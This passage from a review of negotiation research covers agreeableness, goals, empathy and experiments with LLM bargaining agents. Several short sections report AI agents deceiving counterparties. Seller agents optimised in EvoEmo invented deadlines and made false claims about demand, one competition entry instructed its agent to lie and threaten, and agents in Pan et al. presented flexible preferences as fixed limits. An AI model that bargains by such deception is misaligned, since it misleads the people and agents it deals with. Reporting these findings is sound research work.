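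In the first study, 184 pairs haggled over the unit price of an industrial product. The seller could accept no less than $10 and the buyer could pay no more than $35. Agreeableness had almost no simple correlation with gain (−0.07 for buyers and −0.06 for sellers), though people often cite this study as evidence that it is a liability. The harm was that agreeable negotiators made counteroffers closer to the other side's opening offer, and agreeable sellers also lost a little more ground afterwards.

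These effects occurred mainly among people with low targets. Agreeable sellers who aimed high did about as well as disagreeable ones, which supports the case for accommodating people setting a firm target before they negotiate. Barry and Friedman asked about targets after the negotiation, though, so some people may have adjusted their answers to fit the price they got. Later research mostly agrees that the disadvantage is small. *How Much Does Personality in Negotiation Matter?*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, reports that most studies find slightly lower outcomes for agreeable people in distributive negotiations.

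In the second study, 49 pairs negotiated a clause in a shopping mall lease. The developer wanted control over how a large store used its space, while the store wanted to be free to change that use or sublet. Because the pairs could invent their own solutions, there was no payoff table, and two trained raters sorted the 43 completed agreements by their value to each side and by how well they served both sides.

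A pair's combined agreeableness had a correlation of 0.03 with joint utility. Barry and Friedman had considered in advance that agreeableness might have no overall effect. Agreeable people pay attention to the other side's needs and avoid attacks, which should help, but they may state their own needs less clearly, which should hurt. The result is consistent with these effects cancelling out, but also with a modest effect in either direction, because with so few pairs the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.3.

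Cognitive ability, measured by scores on a business school admissions test, correlated with joint utility at 0.40, though it had made no difference to the result in the price negotiation. This fits Pruitt and Lewis's finding that people have to work out how separate pieces of information combine into a better deal, so a pleasant conversation is not enough even if it produces the information.

### Ambitious goals

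A high goal is one way to resist yielding, and experimenters can assign one to a negotiator. In *Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations*, Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner combined 180 results from 32 studies of goals in two-party negotiations, and analysed the negotiator's own outcome separately from the pair's. These are their estimates, in standard deviations, for negotiations where trades were possible.

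| Goal, compared with having none | Negotiator's own outcome | Joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +0.89 | −0.34 |
| Moderate | +1.54 | +0.28 |
| Difficult | +2.01 | +0.40 |

Hossiep and colleagues found that moderate and difficult goals significantly improved the negotiator's own outcome. None of the effects on joint outcomes was statistically significant, and the range for difficult goals was −0.16 to +0.97.

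In a more favourable analysis in the same paper, Hossiep and colleagues calculated the share of the available gain from trading that each group achieved, adjusting for differences between the bargaining tasks. Difficult goals raised that share by 22 percentage points compared with no goal, while easy goals raised it by 1. In the patent task, 22 percentage points would be worth about 264 profit points. The result for difficult goals was only just statistically significant, and it is one of many comparisons in the paper.

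Both estimates of the effect of difficult goals on joint outcomes are positive, which suggests that ambitious negotiators don't usually become so fixed on their own targets that they ignore trades. But the evidence is much stronger that difficult goals benefit the negotiator than that they benefit the pair, so part of what an ambitious negotiator gains probably comes from the other side.

Pairs also achieved more of the possible gain in tasks where trading accounted for more of the payoff, by 0.57 percentage points for each additional percentage point. People seem to look harder for trades when there is more to win from them. But the estimate comes almost entirely from two popular exercises, in which trading accounts for 23 and 63 per cent of the payoff, so some other difference between the exercises could be responsible.

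### Does claiming value stop people creating it?

The main objection to firmness, which Lax and Sebenius described in 1986, is that negotiators who hide or distort their priorities to claim value may never learn enough about each other to trade.

For example, suppose the buyer in the patent task honestly says that the royalty matters most. The seller pretends to care about the royalty just as much, and agrees to 4 per cent only in return for the highest fee and the shortest licence. The buyer then gets 1,500 and the seller 3,400. If the buyer deceives an honest seller in the same way, the figures are reversed.

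| | Seller is open | Seller conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is open** | Each gets 2,600 | Buyer 1,500, seller 3,400 |
| **Buyer conceals** | Buyer 3,400, seller 1,500 | Each gets 2,000 |

The negotiators face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by concealing, whatever the other does, but if both conceal and settle in the middle on every issue, each gets 2,000 instead of the 2,600 they could have had by both being open.

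Several studies support the objection. In *The Best of Both Worlds?*, more contentious pairs did less problem solving, with a correlation of −0.32. *Social Motives in Negotiation* compared cooperative, self-interested and mixed pairs in an experiment with simulated job negotiations. In all three types, the pairs that reached high joint gains shared more information about their priorities and became less contentious.

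Trust may explain part of the connection. In *Social motives and trust in integrative negotiation*, De Dreu, Giebels and Van de Vliert predicted that when cooperative negotiators have more power to punish each other, they will trust each other less and exchange less information about their priorities. On this view, the power to punish can inhibit useful discussion before anyone uses it. In a meta-analysis of 38 studies, Kong, Dirks and Ferrin found broader evidence that trust matters to negotiators' behaviour and results.

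Creating value also doesn't guarantee a share of it. In Barry and Friedman's lease negotiation, developers with higher cognitive ability reached agreements that were better for the store (a correlation of 0.50) and, if anything, slightly worse for themselves (−0.26). The developers apparently solved the store's problems without asking for anything in return. A negotiator who learns only to be open and inventive may therefore mostly benefit the other side.

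Negotiators can't fully escape the dilemma by creating value first and dividing it later. Chang, Hwang and Krasa (2024), in *Integrative Negotiation*, model a collaborative stage followed by ordinary bargaining and find that the stages influence each other. People who expect hard bargaining over the surplus have a reason to be careful about what they reveal while creating it.

But the dilemma is less severe when negotiators insist on a minimum value for the whole deal. In the example, the open buyer ends up with 1,500 because they accept a bad offer. A buyer who discloses the same priority but won't accept less than 2,300 can reject that offer and propose a higher fee in return for a lower royalty. Telling the seller which issue matters most is also less risky than revealing the worst deal the buyer would accept.

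The mixed pairs suggest that people can pursue their own interests while being open and without making threats. Each pair included someone told to care only about their own profit, yet these pairs used no more contention than pairs of cooperators and did more problem solving.

The evidence that firm aims help is stronger than the evidence that contentious tactics do harm, because experimenters have assigned motives and goals but have mostly only observed tactics. Still, the payoffs in the patent task give a reason to be firm about the total value of the package instead of its individual parts. A buyer who insists on 2,300 overall can still agree to any of the nine fees, including the highest, whereas insisting on the lowest fee saves the buyer at most 800 and rules out the concession that is worth 2,000 to the seller.

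## Does empathy help, and whom?

Empathy tends to please the person who receives it. Whether the person who shows it gains anything depends partly on which of three things researchers mean by the word. Suppose a buyer tells the owner of the bicycle that she starts a new job on Monday and has no way to get there. The owner may share her worry. He may work out that a bicycle today is worth more to her than one next week, which is perspective taking. Or he may just say, "That sounds stressful."

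A negotiator can take the other side's perspective, put it into words, or share the other side's feelings, and can do any one of these without the others. Mnookin and colleagues' definition of empathy includes the first two but not shared feeling. Huang and Hadfi linked empathy to worse results for sellers and slightly better results for buyers, but their coefficients are based on labels given to messages, so they mostly reflect what the agents wrote.

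Perspective taking has the best evidence behind it. The evidence that shared feeling costs a negotiator money is much weaker.

### When the price ranges don't overlap

The main experiments are three studies of MBA students that Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues reported in 2008 in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*. Two used the sale of a service station. The buyer's highest possible price was below the lowest the owner could accept, so a deal on price alone was impossible. But the owner wanted the money for a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers to run the station. The students had to discover for themselves that they could settle on a price the buyer could afford if the deal also included a job for the owner.

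In the first study, 24 of 35 pairs found such a deal. A week later, the students answered a questionnaire about how readily they see other people's viewpoints (perspective taking) and feel sorry for them (empathy). Pairs with higher perspective-taking scores succeeded more often, a result right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050). Pairs with higher empathy scores succeeded somewhat less often, but that could be chance (p = 0.098). When Galinsky and colleagues looked at each role separately, only the buyer's perspective taking predicted success. That makes sense, since the owner already knows about the trip and the buyer has to find out.

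This evidence is weak, though, because only 11 pairs failed and the regression used eight variables to explain those failures. The students also filled in the questionnaire after negotiating, so those who had found the clever solution may have rated their own insight more highly as a result.

The second study is stronger because the experimenters assigned the buyers' approach. They gave 76 new pairs the same exercise and varied only the buyer's instructions. One group of buyers read instructions to focus on their own role. The other two groups read instructions to take the owner's perspective, one by imagining what the owner was feeling about the sale, and the other by imagining what the owner was thinking and what "their interests and purposes" were.

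| Buyer's instructions | Pairs | Reached a deal | Owner's satisfaction with treatment (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on own role | 23 | 39% | 5.0 |
| Imagine the owner's feelings | 28 | 54% | 6.3 |
| Imagine the owner's thoughts and interests | 25 | 76% | 5.7 |

Buyers who thought about the owner's interests clearly did better than those who focused on their own role. Those who thought about the owner's feelings had a smaller lead over the role-focused buyers, which could easily be chance (p = 0.30). The 22-point gap between thinking about interests and thinking about feelings could also be chance, though less easily (p = 0.089). The study therefore shows that thinking about interests helps, but not that it helps more than thinking about feelings.

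The wording also gave an advantage to buyers who were thinking about the owner's purpose in selling, because a single question about it could reveal the sailing trip, the key fact in the exercise. Buyers who were wondering whether the owner was sad to leave might also hear about the trip, but less directly.

Empathy ranked first only on the owners' satisfaction, where all three differences are statistically significant. Galinsky and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this goodwill might help in later negotiations or in disputes where people arrive angry and want to be heard.

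### Who gets the extra value

In the third study, 73 pairs negotiated a job offer with eight issues. On two issues, including salary, the recruiter and the candidate wanted opposite things and cared equally. On another two, they wanted the same thing, such as a post in San Francisco. The remaining four allowed logrolling. For example, the bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, while vacation days were worth up to 1,600 to the candidate and 4,000 to the recruiter. The highest possible combined score was 13,200 points.

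This time only the recruiters received special instructions. Some had to imagine what it would feel like to be in the candidate's situation, and others had to understand what the candidate was thinking.

| Recruiter's instructions | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total | Pairs reaching 13,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |
| Imagine the candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
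| Understand the candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |

Perspective taking raised the total by 1,189 points, and both sides gained on average. Empathy raised it by 750 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). Candidates facing empathisers did 1,173 points better, while the empathisers did 423 points worse. Galinsky and colleagues conclude that the extra value went mostly to the empathisers' opponents.

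The study doesn't establish that empathy lowers the empathiser's own score. Recruiters who empathised averaged 423 points less than control recruiters, but scores varied so much that the margin of error is about 1,300 points either way. The paper's p-value of 0.145 for the loss comes from a test that adjusts for the candidate's score. The published averages and spreads reproduce that test almost exactly, and the adjusted difference is about 600 points in the empathisers' favour. This means they tended to earn more than control recruiters whose candidates did equally well, which doesn't show whether empathy raised or lowered a recruiter's own score.

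The same adjustment makes the perspective takers' result look stronger. The paper reports their lead of 705 points over the control group as significant, but without the adjustment the margin of error is about 1,400 points. The finding on joint gain doesn't depend on the adjustment and is the most dependable result of the three studies. Even there, the direct comparison between perspective taking and empathy is inconclusive (p = 0.22).

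### Kind words at the campsite

Experiments that only give students instructions can't show what sympathetic words do, because nobody checks what the students then say. Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) studied the words themselves in *CaSiNo*. In their campsite negotiations, each package of food, water or firewood was worth 5, 4 or 3 points, depending on each person's randomly assigned priorities. Afterwards, both participants rated their satisfaction with the outcome and how much they liked the other person.

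Three annotators labelled the messages in 396 of the conversations. They marked a message as empathetic when it responded kindly to something in the other camper's personal situation, as in "Oh I wouldn't want for you to freeze". They found 254 such messages but often disagreed about which ones qualified. Their agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.42 for empathy, compared with 0.81 for small talk. Chawla and colleagues therefore left empathy out of their analysis and report no correlation between the label and points, satisfaction or liking.

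One sample message shows why the empathy label is hard to apply. A camper tells his neighbour he is glad the neighbour's group likes big fires, because his own group doesn't care much for them. The annotators gave this message three labels: small talk, empathy and "no need". The friendliness may make the neighbour like him, but learning that he can spare the firewood is what helps them reach a good deal.

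Some of the other labels are close to sympathetic talk or its opposite. Asterisks in this table mark statistically significant correlations.

| What the speaker did more often | Speaker's points | Partner's points | Partner's satisfaction | Partner's liking for speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made small talk | −0.002 | −0.025 | +0.068 | +0.127* |
| Said they could spare an item | −0.066 | +0.063 | +0.083* | +0.089* |
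| Played down the partner's needs | +0.008 | −0.054 | −0.131* | −0.151* |
| Pleaded the needs of others, such as children | −0.045 | −0.174* | −0.160* | −0.113* |

Friendly campers were better liked but earned no more points. None of the cooperative labels that Chawla and colleagues analysed correlates significantly with either side's points, so their statement that cooperative strategies tend to go with more favourable outcomes holds only for satisfaction and liking. The correlations with liking are also small, and they can't separate the effect of a camper's own friendliness from that of the partner's, because campers who made small talk nearly always had partners who did the same.

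The last row covers people who asked for sympathy instead of offering it. Campers who said their children needed food scored no higher than others, and their partners scored lower.

### Pleading with a machine

Language models seemed easier to sway. In early 2024, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games for LLM agents, in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* They had a plain GPT-4 agent play against a second one, which they told in some games to "fake being desperate" and to beg. They ran 80 negotiations for each pairing in each game. Feigned desperation raised the second agent's payoff by about 20 per cent.

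Players had more room to improve in some games than in others. In the price negotiation, the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer would pay up to 60. GPT-4 buyers without a persona already paid only about 41 on average, so begging could gain them very little unless the seller sold at a loss. The clearest change came when the agents divided $100. A desperate second player often got more than half, which an ordinary one almost never did.

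Bianchi and colleagues also tried an agent that insulted its opponent. It won 82 per cent of the $100 games that had a winner, but averaged about $49, no better than an agent without a persona, because some of the talks collapsed. The desperate agent's results show that pleading can win money without making talks collapse.

Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, repeated the price game with six models from 2023 and 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They assigned seven personas, including a "cooperative" one that favoured "understanding and empathy over persuasion".

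| Persona | Average price as seller | Average price as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| Desperate | 47.5 | 46.7 |
| Cooperative | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Competitive | 56.0 | 46.4 |

Desperate buyers saved about 4 of the 20 units in the agreement zone, about as much as competitive buyers. Desperate sellers gained nothing on average. The prompt may partly explain this, since the sample printed by Jeon and colleagues tells a desperate seller to beg to lower the amount it has to spend, which is a buyer's goal. Agents with the cooperative persona did worse than agents with no persona in both roles, particularly as sellers. That persona also told agents to accommodate the other side, so their losses can't be attributed to empathy alone.

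A plea can work without arousing sympathy. In one of Jeon and colleagues' sample negotiations, the buyer at first dismissed the seller's distress as a tactic in its private reasoning. Several messages later, the buyer took the same distress as a sign that 50 really was the seller's lowest price and accepted, although the seller could have gone down to 40.

Negative emotion without a plea seems to work badly. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned emotions to buyers and sellers played by five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, in negotiations over 350 consumer products. Neutral buyers reached a deal 15.3 per cent of the time, sad buyers 6.3 per cent and fearful buyers 3.5 per cent. These rates are low partly because half of the negotiations gave the buyer a budget below the seller's cost. Sad buyers who reached a deal got 10 per cent off the retail price,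 hardly more than the 8.6 per cent for neutral buyers. Fearful buyers got 17.4 per cent off, about twice as much as neutral buyers, but reached less than a quarter as many deals.

Luca and colleagues also told fearful agents to avoid risky concessions, and this instruction, rather than sympathy from the seller, could explain the larger discount. Deal rates were similar when they removed these instructions and only named the emotion, so the loss of deals doesn't depend on that wording.

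Sellers can use emotion too. *EvoEmo* (2025) optimised seller agents' emotional expression for profit, and the agents learned to invent deadlines and make false claims about demand. An agent that responds to feelings therefore needs a way to check the facts behind those feelings. None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, which may be harder to sway.

### Changing the tone from inside the model

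A prompt that asks for empathy may also change an agent's goals. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, changed a model's manner more directly, through activation steering. As a language model processes text, it turns each piece into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these numbers over sentences that showed a behaviour and over sentences that lacked it, then added the difference back while the model wrote:

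steered activation = original activation + strength × (average with the behaviour − average without it)

In one study, researchers built separate steering directions for emotional support and for bargaining. They tested the emotional support direction only in everyday chat, so the study can't show what an empathetic buyer would gain. It does show that a model can sound sympathetic without understanding what was said. In a chat about sledding, the steered model answered "My roommates" with "You have grown up into such an amazing person."

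For bargaining, Chebrolu and colleagues steered the buyer with a direction drawn from cooperative counter-offers, such as a buyer saying they understand the seller's price before suggesting a lower one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, played the buyer, and Mistral 7B played the seller. The models took over human dialogues from the CraigslistBargain collection at a point where the seller had already lowered the price. Steering changed the buyer's language a great deal in the 515 longer conversations.

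| Buyer's behaviour or result | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed gratitude | 18% | 51% |
| Apologised | 10% | 36% |
| Made indirect requests | 12% | 45% |
| Was direct | 47% | 21% |
| Agreement rate | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| Price improvement for the buyer | 0.25% | 0.71% |

All the changes in language are statistically significant, but those in agreement and price are not. In a larger test in which the buyer wrote only one message, steering improved the price by a statistically significant 0.83 percentage points, or 83 cents on a $100 item. But the steered buyer did no better than one given an ordinary prompt to bargain politely and skilfully.

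This is a weak test of whether a soft manner helps, though its design favoured softness. In the longer conversations, the seller's instructions were to consider a sensible counter-offer if the buyer was polite and gave good reasons, and to stay firm if the buyer was rude. Even so, the much politer buyer gained little or nothing. The agreement figures need particular caution because the researchers counted agreements by searching for keywords in the seller's last message. An earlier tuning run at the same steering strength also gave a rate of 78 per cent, and they don't explain the difference.

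### When understanding changes the offer

In the job negotiation, the same insight can guide a recruiter's offers or merely make the recruiter more lenient. Suppose a recruiter realises how much the candidate wants the bonus. The recruiter could respond in any of the following ways, which involve only the bonus and vacation days and assume that a halfway settlement gives each side half its possible points.

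| Settlement | Recruiter | Candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 2,800 | 2,800 | 5,600 |
| Give the full bonus, meet halfway on vacation | 2,000 | 4,800 | 6,800 |
| Give the full bonus in return for fewer vacation days | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

Compared with settling halfway, a recruiter who grants the bonus out of sympathy and asks for nothing in return adds 1,200 points to the joint total but ends up 800 points worse off. Empathisers showed the same pattern on average, with a larger joint total and a smaller score for themselves. A recruiter who understands the candidate equally well but asks for fewer vacation days in return ends up 1,200 points better off than at the halfway settlement.

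Perspective taking doesn't guarantee that second step. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, agents that received a summary of the other side's priorities identified them accurately and early in their private reasoning. They then moved their offers towards what the other side wanted without reliably getting something they valued in return, which helps explain why informed sellers lost ground. When the researchers required each agent to name a concession and a demand before every offer, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

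Empathy informs a negotiator when it reveals a fact that makes a new offer possible, such as the service station owner's need for a job after the sailing trip, and the negotiator uses that fact to propose an exchange. It merely softens the negotiator when it changes only the tone or the size of the concession. A sympathetic buyer could have offered the owner the entire budget, and the owner would still have had to refuse.

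## What happens when AI negotiators are built to be warm or dominant?

In a competition with about 120,000 negotiations, AI agents with warmer instructions made more deals. They therefore earned more in negotiations over several issues, even though they got slightly worse terms in each deal. Agents with dominant instructions got slightly better terms. Experiments from 2026 suggest that an agent's offers matter more than its manner, and that its firmness depends heavily on the underlying model and its training.

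### The competition

Vaccaro and colleagues recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. The entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted their agents for an unseen negotiation over a table. After getting the results, they had five days to revise their instructions for the final.

In the final's three tasks, the agents negotiated the price of a chair, a lease between a landlord and a tenant, and a job offer. The lease and the job offer covered several issues and allowed logrolling. For each negotiation, the software added the entrant's instructions to a standard task description, which included the option to walk away. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

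Each agent negotiated with all the others. The regression for the chair covers 41,209 negotiations, which is 203 squared, so probably 203 agents each faced every agent, including a copy of itself, in both roles. These figures come from the 2025 version of the study. A later version appeared in the journal *PNAS*, as MIT Sloan (2026) announced in June.

GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and one of the researchers independently rated some of them as a check. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and understanding the other side without judging it, so it combines softness and empathy. Dominance meant being assertive, using competitive tactics and focusing on self-interest.

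Four of the entries show what the scores capture:

| Entry | Warmth | Dominance | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser | 0 | 0 | Be the worst negotiator possible |
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 25 | Thank and praise the other side constantly |
| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | Make extreme demands, lie and threaten |
| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | Listen and sympathise, but open with an extreme offer |

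Neither score measures concessions. Mr. Nice Guy's instructions also suggest offering $0 for the table in return for finding the seller other customers, which is an extreme opening offer whatever the tone.

The researchers then fitted this equation for each outcome:

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × warmth + b₂ × dominance + error

b₁ is the difference in outcome associated with one extra point of warmth among agents with the same dominance, and b₂ is the equivalent for dominance. They used a logistic regression for the chance of a deal, in which the same sum gives the logarithm of the odds. They also widened the margins of error because the same agents appeared in hundreds of negotiations.

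### More deals on slightly worse terms

Warmer agents reached more deals in both kinds of negotiation. For an agent with a dominance score of 50, the regressions predict that raising warmth from 0 to 100 lifts the deal rate from 55 to 73 per cent in negotiations over the chair and from 57 to 73 per cent in those over several issues. Dominance made almost no difference to the deal rate.

The other results are easiest to compare as the predicted change when a score rises from 0 to 100. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

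| Outcome | Warmth | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Own points, all multi-issue negotiations | +259* | +29 |
| Joint points, all multi-issue negotiations | +547* | +32 |
| Own points, completed multi-issue deals | −61* | +41* |
| Joint points, completed multi-issue deals | +1 | −11* |
| Value claimed, all chair negotiations | +4.9 | +5.1 |
| Value claimed, completed chair sales | −3.5 | +6.7 |

A completed multi-issue deal was worth about 1,800 points to the agent and 4,300 points to the pair. The figures for the agent's own points probably cover only one of the two roles, because they come from half as many observations and average much less than half the joint total.

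Warmer agents tended to earn more across all multi-issue negotiations but less in those that ended in a deal. An example with rounded numbers close to the regression results shows how both can be true. The averages and spreads imply that an agent got about 500 points when a negotiation failed, presumably the value of its alternative to a deal.

| | Cold agent | Warm agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deals in 100 negotiations | 60 | 72 |
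| Points per deal | 1,820 | 1,770 |
| Points per impasse | 500 | 500 |
| Average over all 100 | 1,292 | 1,414 |

The warm agent earns 50 fewer points per deal than the cold agent but makes 12 more deals, each worth far more than an impasse. Its average would have to fall to 1,600 points per deal for the cold agent to do as well overall.

The warm agent's lower average per deal doesn't prove that warmth made it concede more, because deals that are hard to close may be less profitable. Suppose it averages 1,820 points in the 60 negotiations that the cold agent would also have completed, and 1,520 in the 12 that only the warm agent can close. Its overall average is then 1,770 points per deal.

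Warmer agents also had larger joint totals, but only because they reached more deals. Among pairs that reached a deal, the total varied little, typically by about 87 points either way. The agents may have found most of the available trades regardless of their manner, or the tasks may have made those trades hard to miss.

Satisfaction followed the same pattern. After each negotiation, the agents answered a questionnaire about how they felt it had gone. They rated the warmest agents about half a point higher than the coldest across all negotiations, but at most 0.02 points higher in completed deals. The agents seem to have given high ratings when they reached a deal, largely regardless of how kindly their counterpart had spoken.

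In a separate part of the competition, 259 people negotiated with the agents and answered the same questionnaire. Their ratings correlated at 0.54 with those of the AI counterparts. That supports using AI ratings as a rough guide to how people will feel, but it doesn't show that people agree to more deals with a warm agent.

### What dominance earned

The most dominant agents earned about 41 points more per completed multi-issue deal than the least dominant, or a little over 2 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this difference as significant at the 1 per cent level, but their regression table shows significance only at the 5 per cent level. The two sides' joint total was 11 points lower, or about 0.3 per cent, in deals involving the most dominant agents. With so many negotiations, even a loss that small can be statistically significant, so the competition is poor evidence that dominance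 seriously damages joint gains.

In the negotiation over the chair, neither warmth nor dominance was significantly related to the value an agent claimed. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful gain from either.

Walsh, writing for MIT Sloan about the competition, reports that aggressive agents were more likely to cause an impasse. This seems to conflict with the near-zero effect of dominance on deal rates, but both findings can be true if the aggressive agents were also cold. The regression predicts a deal rate of about 58 per cent for an agent with The Art of the Deal's scores and 73 per cent for one with Therapist 2.0's, and nearly all of that gap comes from the difference in warmth.

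The researchers also tested whether the effect of warmth depended on how dominant the agent was, and found no significant interaction for any outcome. This fits Mnookin and colleagues' argument that empathy and assertiveness are separate dimensions. On this evidence, making a warm agent more dominant shouldn't lose the extra deals that warmth brings.

In the transcripts, warmer agents expressed gratitude much more often (a correlation of 0.67) and used more tentative phrasing. Dominant agents hedged less and asked more direct questions (a correlation of 0.31). Such questions can reveal what the other side wants, so some of what the researchers call dominance may have helped by drawing out that information.

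### The best all-round agent

The agent with the best combined results prepared its case step by step before it negotiated. Its instructions used chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers. The agent had to work through five subjects:

- its role and the order of its goals
- the value of each item or feature
- its acceptable price range and walk-away point
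- what the other side probably wanted and knew
- which of several strategies suited the situation

The agent also had instructions not to share this analysis with the other side. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, compared with an average of 68 or 69 per cent. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction.

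High scores on all of these measures show that an agent could claim a large share without giving up deals or goodwill. It's unclear how much the preparation contributed, because nobody ran the same agent without it. The advantage may also be smaller today, since many newer models reason at length by default before answering.

### What the entrants' choices leave open

Unlike the strategy labels in Huang and Hadfi's study, these scores can't reflect a counterpart's behaviour, because the entrants wrote the instructions beforehand.

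But the entrants chose their agents' styles, and warm instructions may have contained other good advice. Therapist 2.0 was instructed never to walk away from a deal that was better than its alternative, and that rule alone would raise its deal rate. At least one cold agent, Loser, was designed to do badly. To isolate the effect of warmth, an experimenter would have to add it at random to otherwise identical instructions.

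Using a single small model may matter even more. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini closed only about half of the feasible deals, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99 per cent. An agent that loses many deals can gain a lot if warmth saves some of them. But if a cold agent closed 97 deals in 100 and a warm one closed 99, with the same points per deal as before, the cold agent would average 1,780 points and the warm one 1,757, so warmth would lower its user's score.

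In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees. The researchers repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Because the agents were swapping books, this is weak evidence about prices, but it is a reason to repeat the competition with other models before relying on its estimates.

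### Assigning warmth and dominance

Vaccaro and Curhan propose "personality engineering", a method that would solve the problem of entrants choosing their own styles. The experimenter sets each agent's warmth and dominance on continuous scales, for example 50 out of 100 for both, and measures how the results change with the settings. The scales come from the interpersonal circumplex, a map of social behaviour that psychologists have long used.

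People are poor subjects for experiments on warmth and dominance. Two people told to be "somewhat warm" will interpret the instruction differently, and both may abandon it if the other side is rude. Few people can stay very warm and very dominant at once, the combination many negotiation theories recommend. An AI agent can attempt any combination and starts each negotiation without resentment from the last one.

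Experiments that vary the warmth and dominance of AI negotiators could show which settings earn most, and whether that depends on the number of issues or on how badly each side needs a deal. Warmth may help most at the start, when the parties are deciding what to reveal, and dominance near the end, when they commit to terms. Experimenters could test this by having an agent switch from warmth to dominance at a fixed point, which people find hard to do reliably.

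Vaccaro and Curhan present a research plan, with no new results. They acknowledge that going from 60 to 70 on the warmth scale may not change behaviour as much as going from 70 to 80, and that the same setting may produce different behaviour in different models. They suggest checking agents with personality questionnaires and ratings of how the agents behave. The ratings are essential because Huang and Hadfi found that GPT-3.5 could describe itself as having its assigned personality without bargaining accordingly.

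### Five models with the same instructions

A tournament at Yale shows how much agents can differ when nobody assigns them a style. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, five leading models of 2025 negotiated prices under the same instructions, which advised ambitious opening offers and shrinking concessions. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Of the 600 products, 400 had an agreement zone.

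These are the results for those 400 products. The shares are percentages of the agreement zone in completed deals.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

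OpenAI's o3 took the largest share in both roles and also had the highest deal rates, so its hard bargaining didn't reduce the joint gain. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up an average of 55 per cent of its remaining margin each round.

Those concessions still left o3 with a high price. If its reservation price is $50, o3 opens at about $152 and comes down to $96 after one concession at its average rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which conceded 43 per cent per round, might open at $105 and come down to $81. It also had the lowest deal rate of the five sellers. A high opening offer followed by large concessions therefore worked better than a moderate offer followed by smaller concessions.

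Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, giving up 67 per cent of its remaining margin per round, compared with 47 per cent for o3. A buyer with a limit of $100 and a current bid of $60 would next offer $87 at Flash's rate and $79 at o3's. Flash got the smallest share and, more surprisingly, the fewest deals.

The Yale researchers conclude that cooperativeness without firmness lowers both a buyer's deal rate and its share of the gains. Quick concessions explain a small share, but they should make a deal easier to reach. The researchers also describe Flash as cautious and associate its low deal rate with more walk-aways. Its negotiations were the shortest of any buyer's, averaging 5.7 rounds, so it may have lost deals by giving up early. A buyer that concedes quickly but stays until the end might do better. As a seller, Flash was competitive.

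With only five models, it is also hard to tell which behavior mattered. The model o3 opened high, conceded quickly as a seller and slowly as a buyer, and reasoned at length before it acted. Any of these behaviors could have contributed to its success, and nobody varied them separately.

Hard bargaining did cause harm when no price was acceptable to both sides. When o3 was the buyer, its counterparts sold at a loss in 5 per cent of these negotiations. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent. As the buyer, o3 almost never accepted a loss. If the seller's minimum is $60, the buyer's maximum is $50 and they agree on $45, the buyer gains $5 and the seller loses $15, so together they are $10 worse off than with no deal.

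### Agents become firmer when a user is involved

An agent's firmness can change even when its persona and model stay the same. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiations with and without an active user. In one version, the agent received a written description of the user's preferences and then acted alone. In the other, it had to ask the user for these preferences, could consult the user during the talks and needed the user's consent to the final deal. GPT-5.6 Terra simulated the user. The counterpart used the same model as the agent and had no user to consult.

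Across 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, agents with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. They behaved differently in several ways:

- Their opening offers were more ambitious, by 0.30 standard deviations on average, though not in every game.
- Their concessions were smaller in six of the seven games, by 0.37 standard deviations on average.
- They made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9.
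- They presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17 per cent of negotiations, up from 3 per cent.

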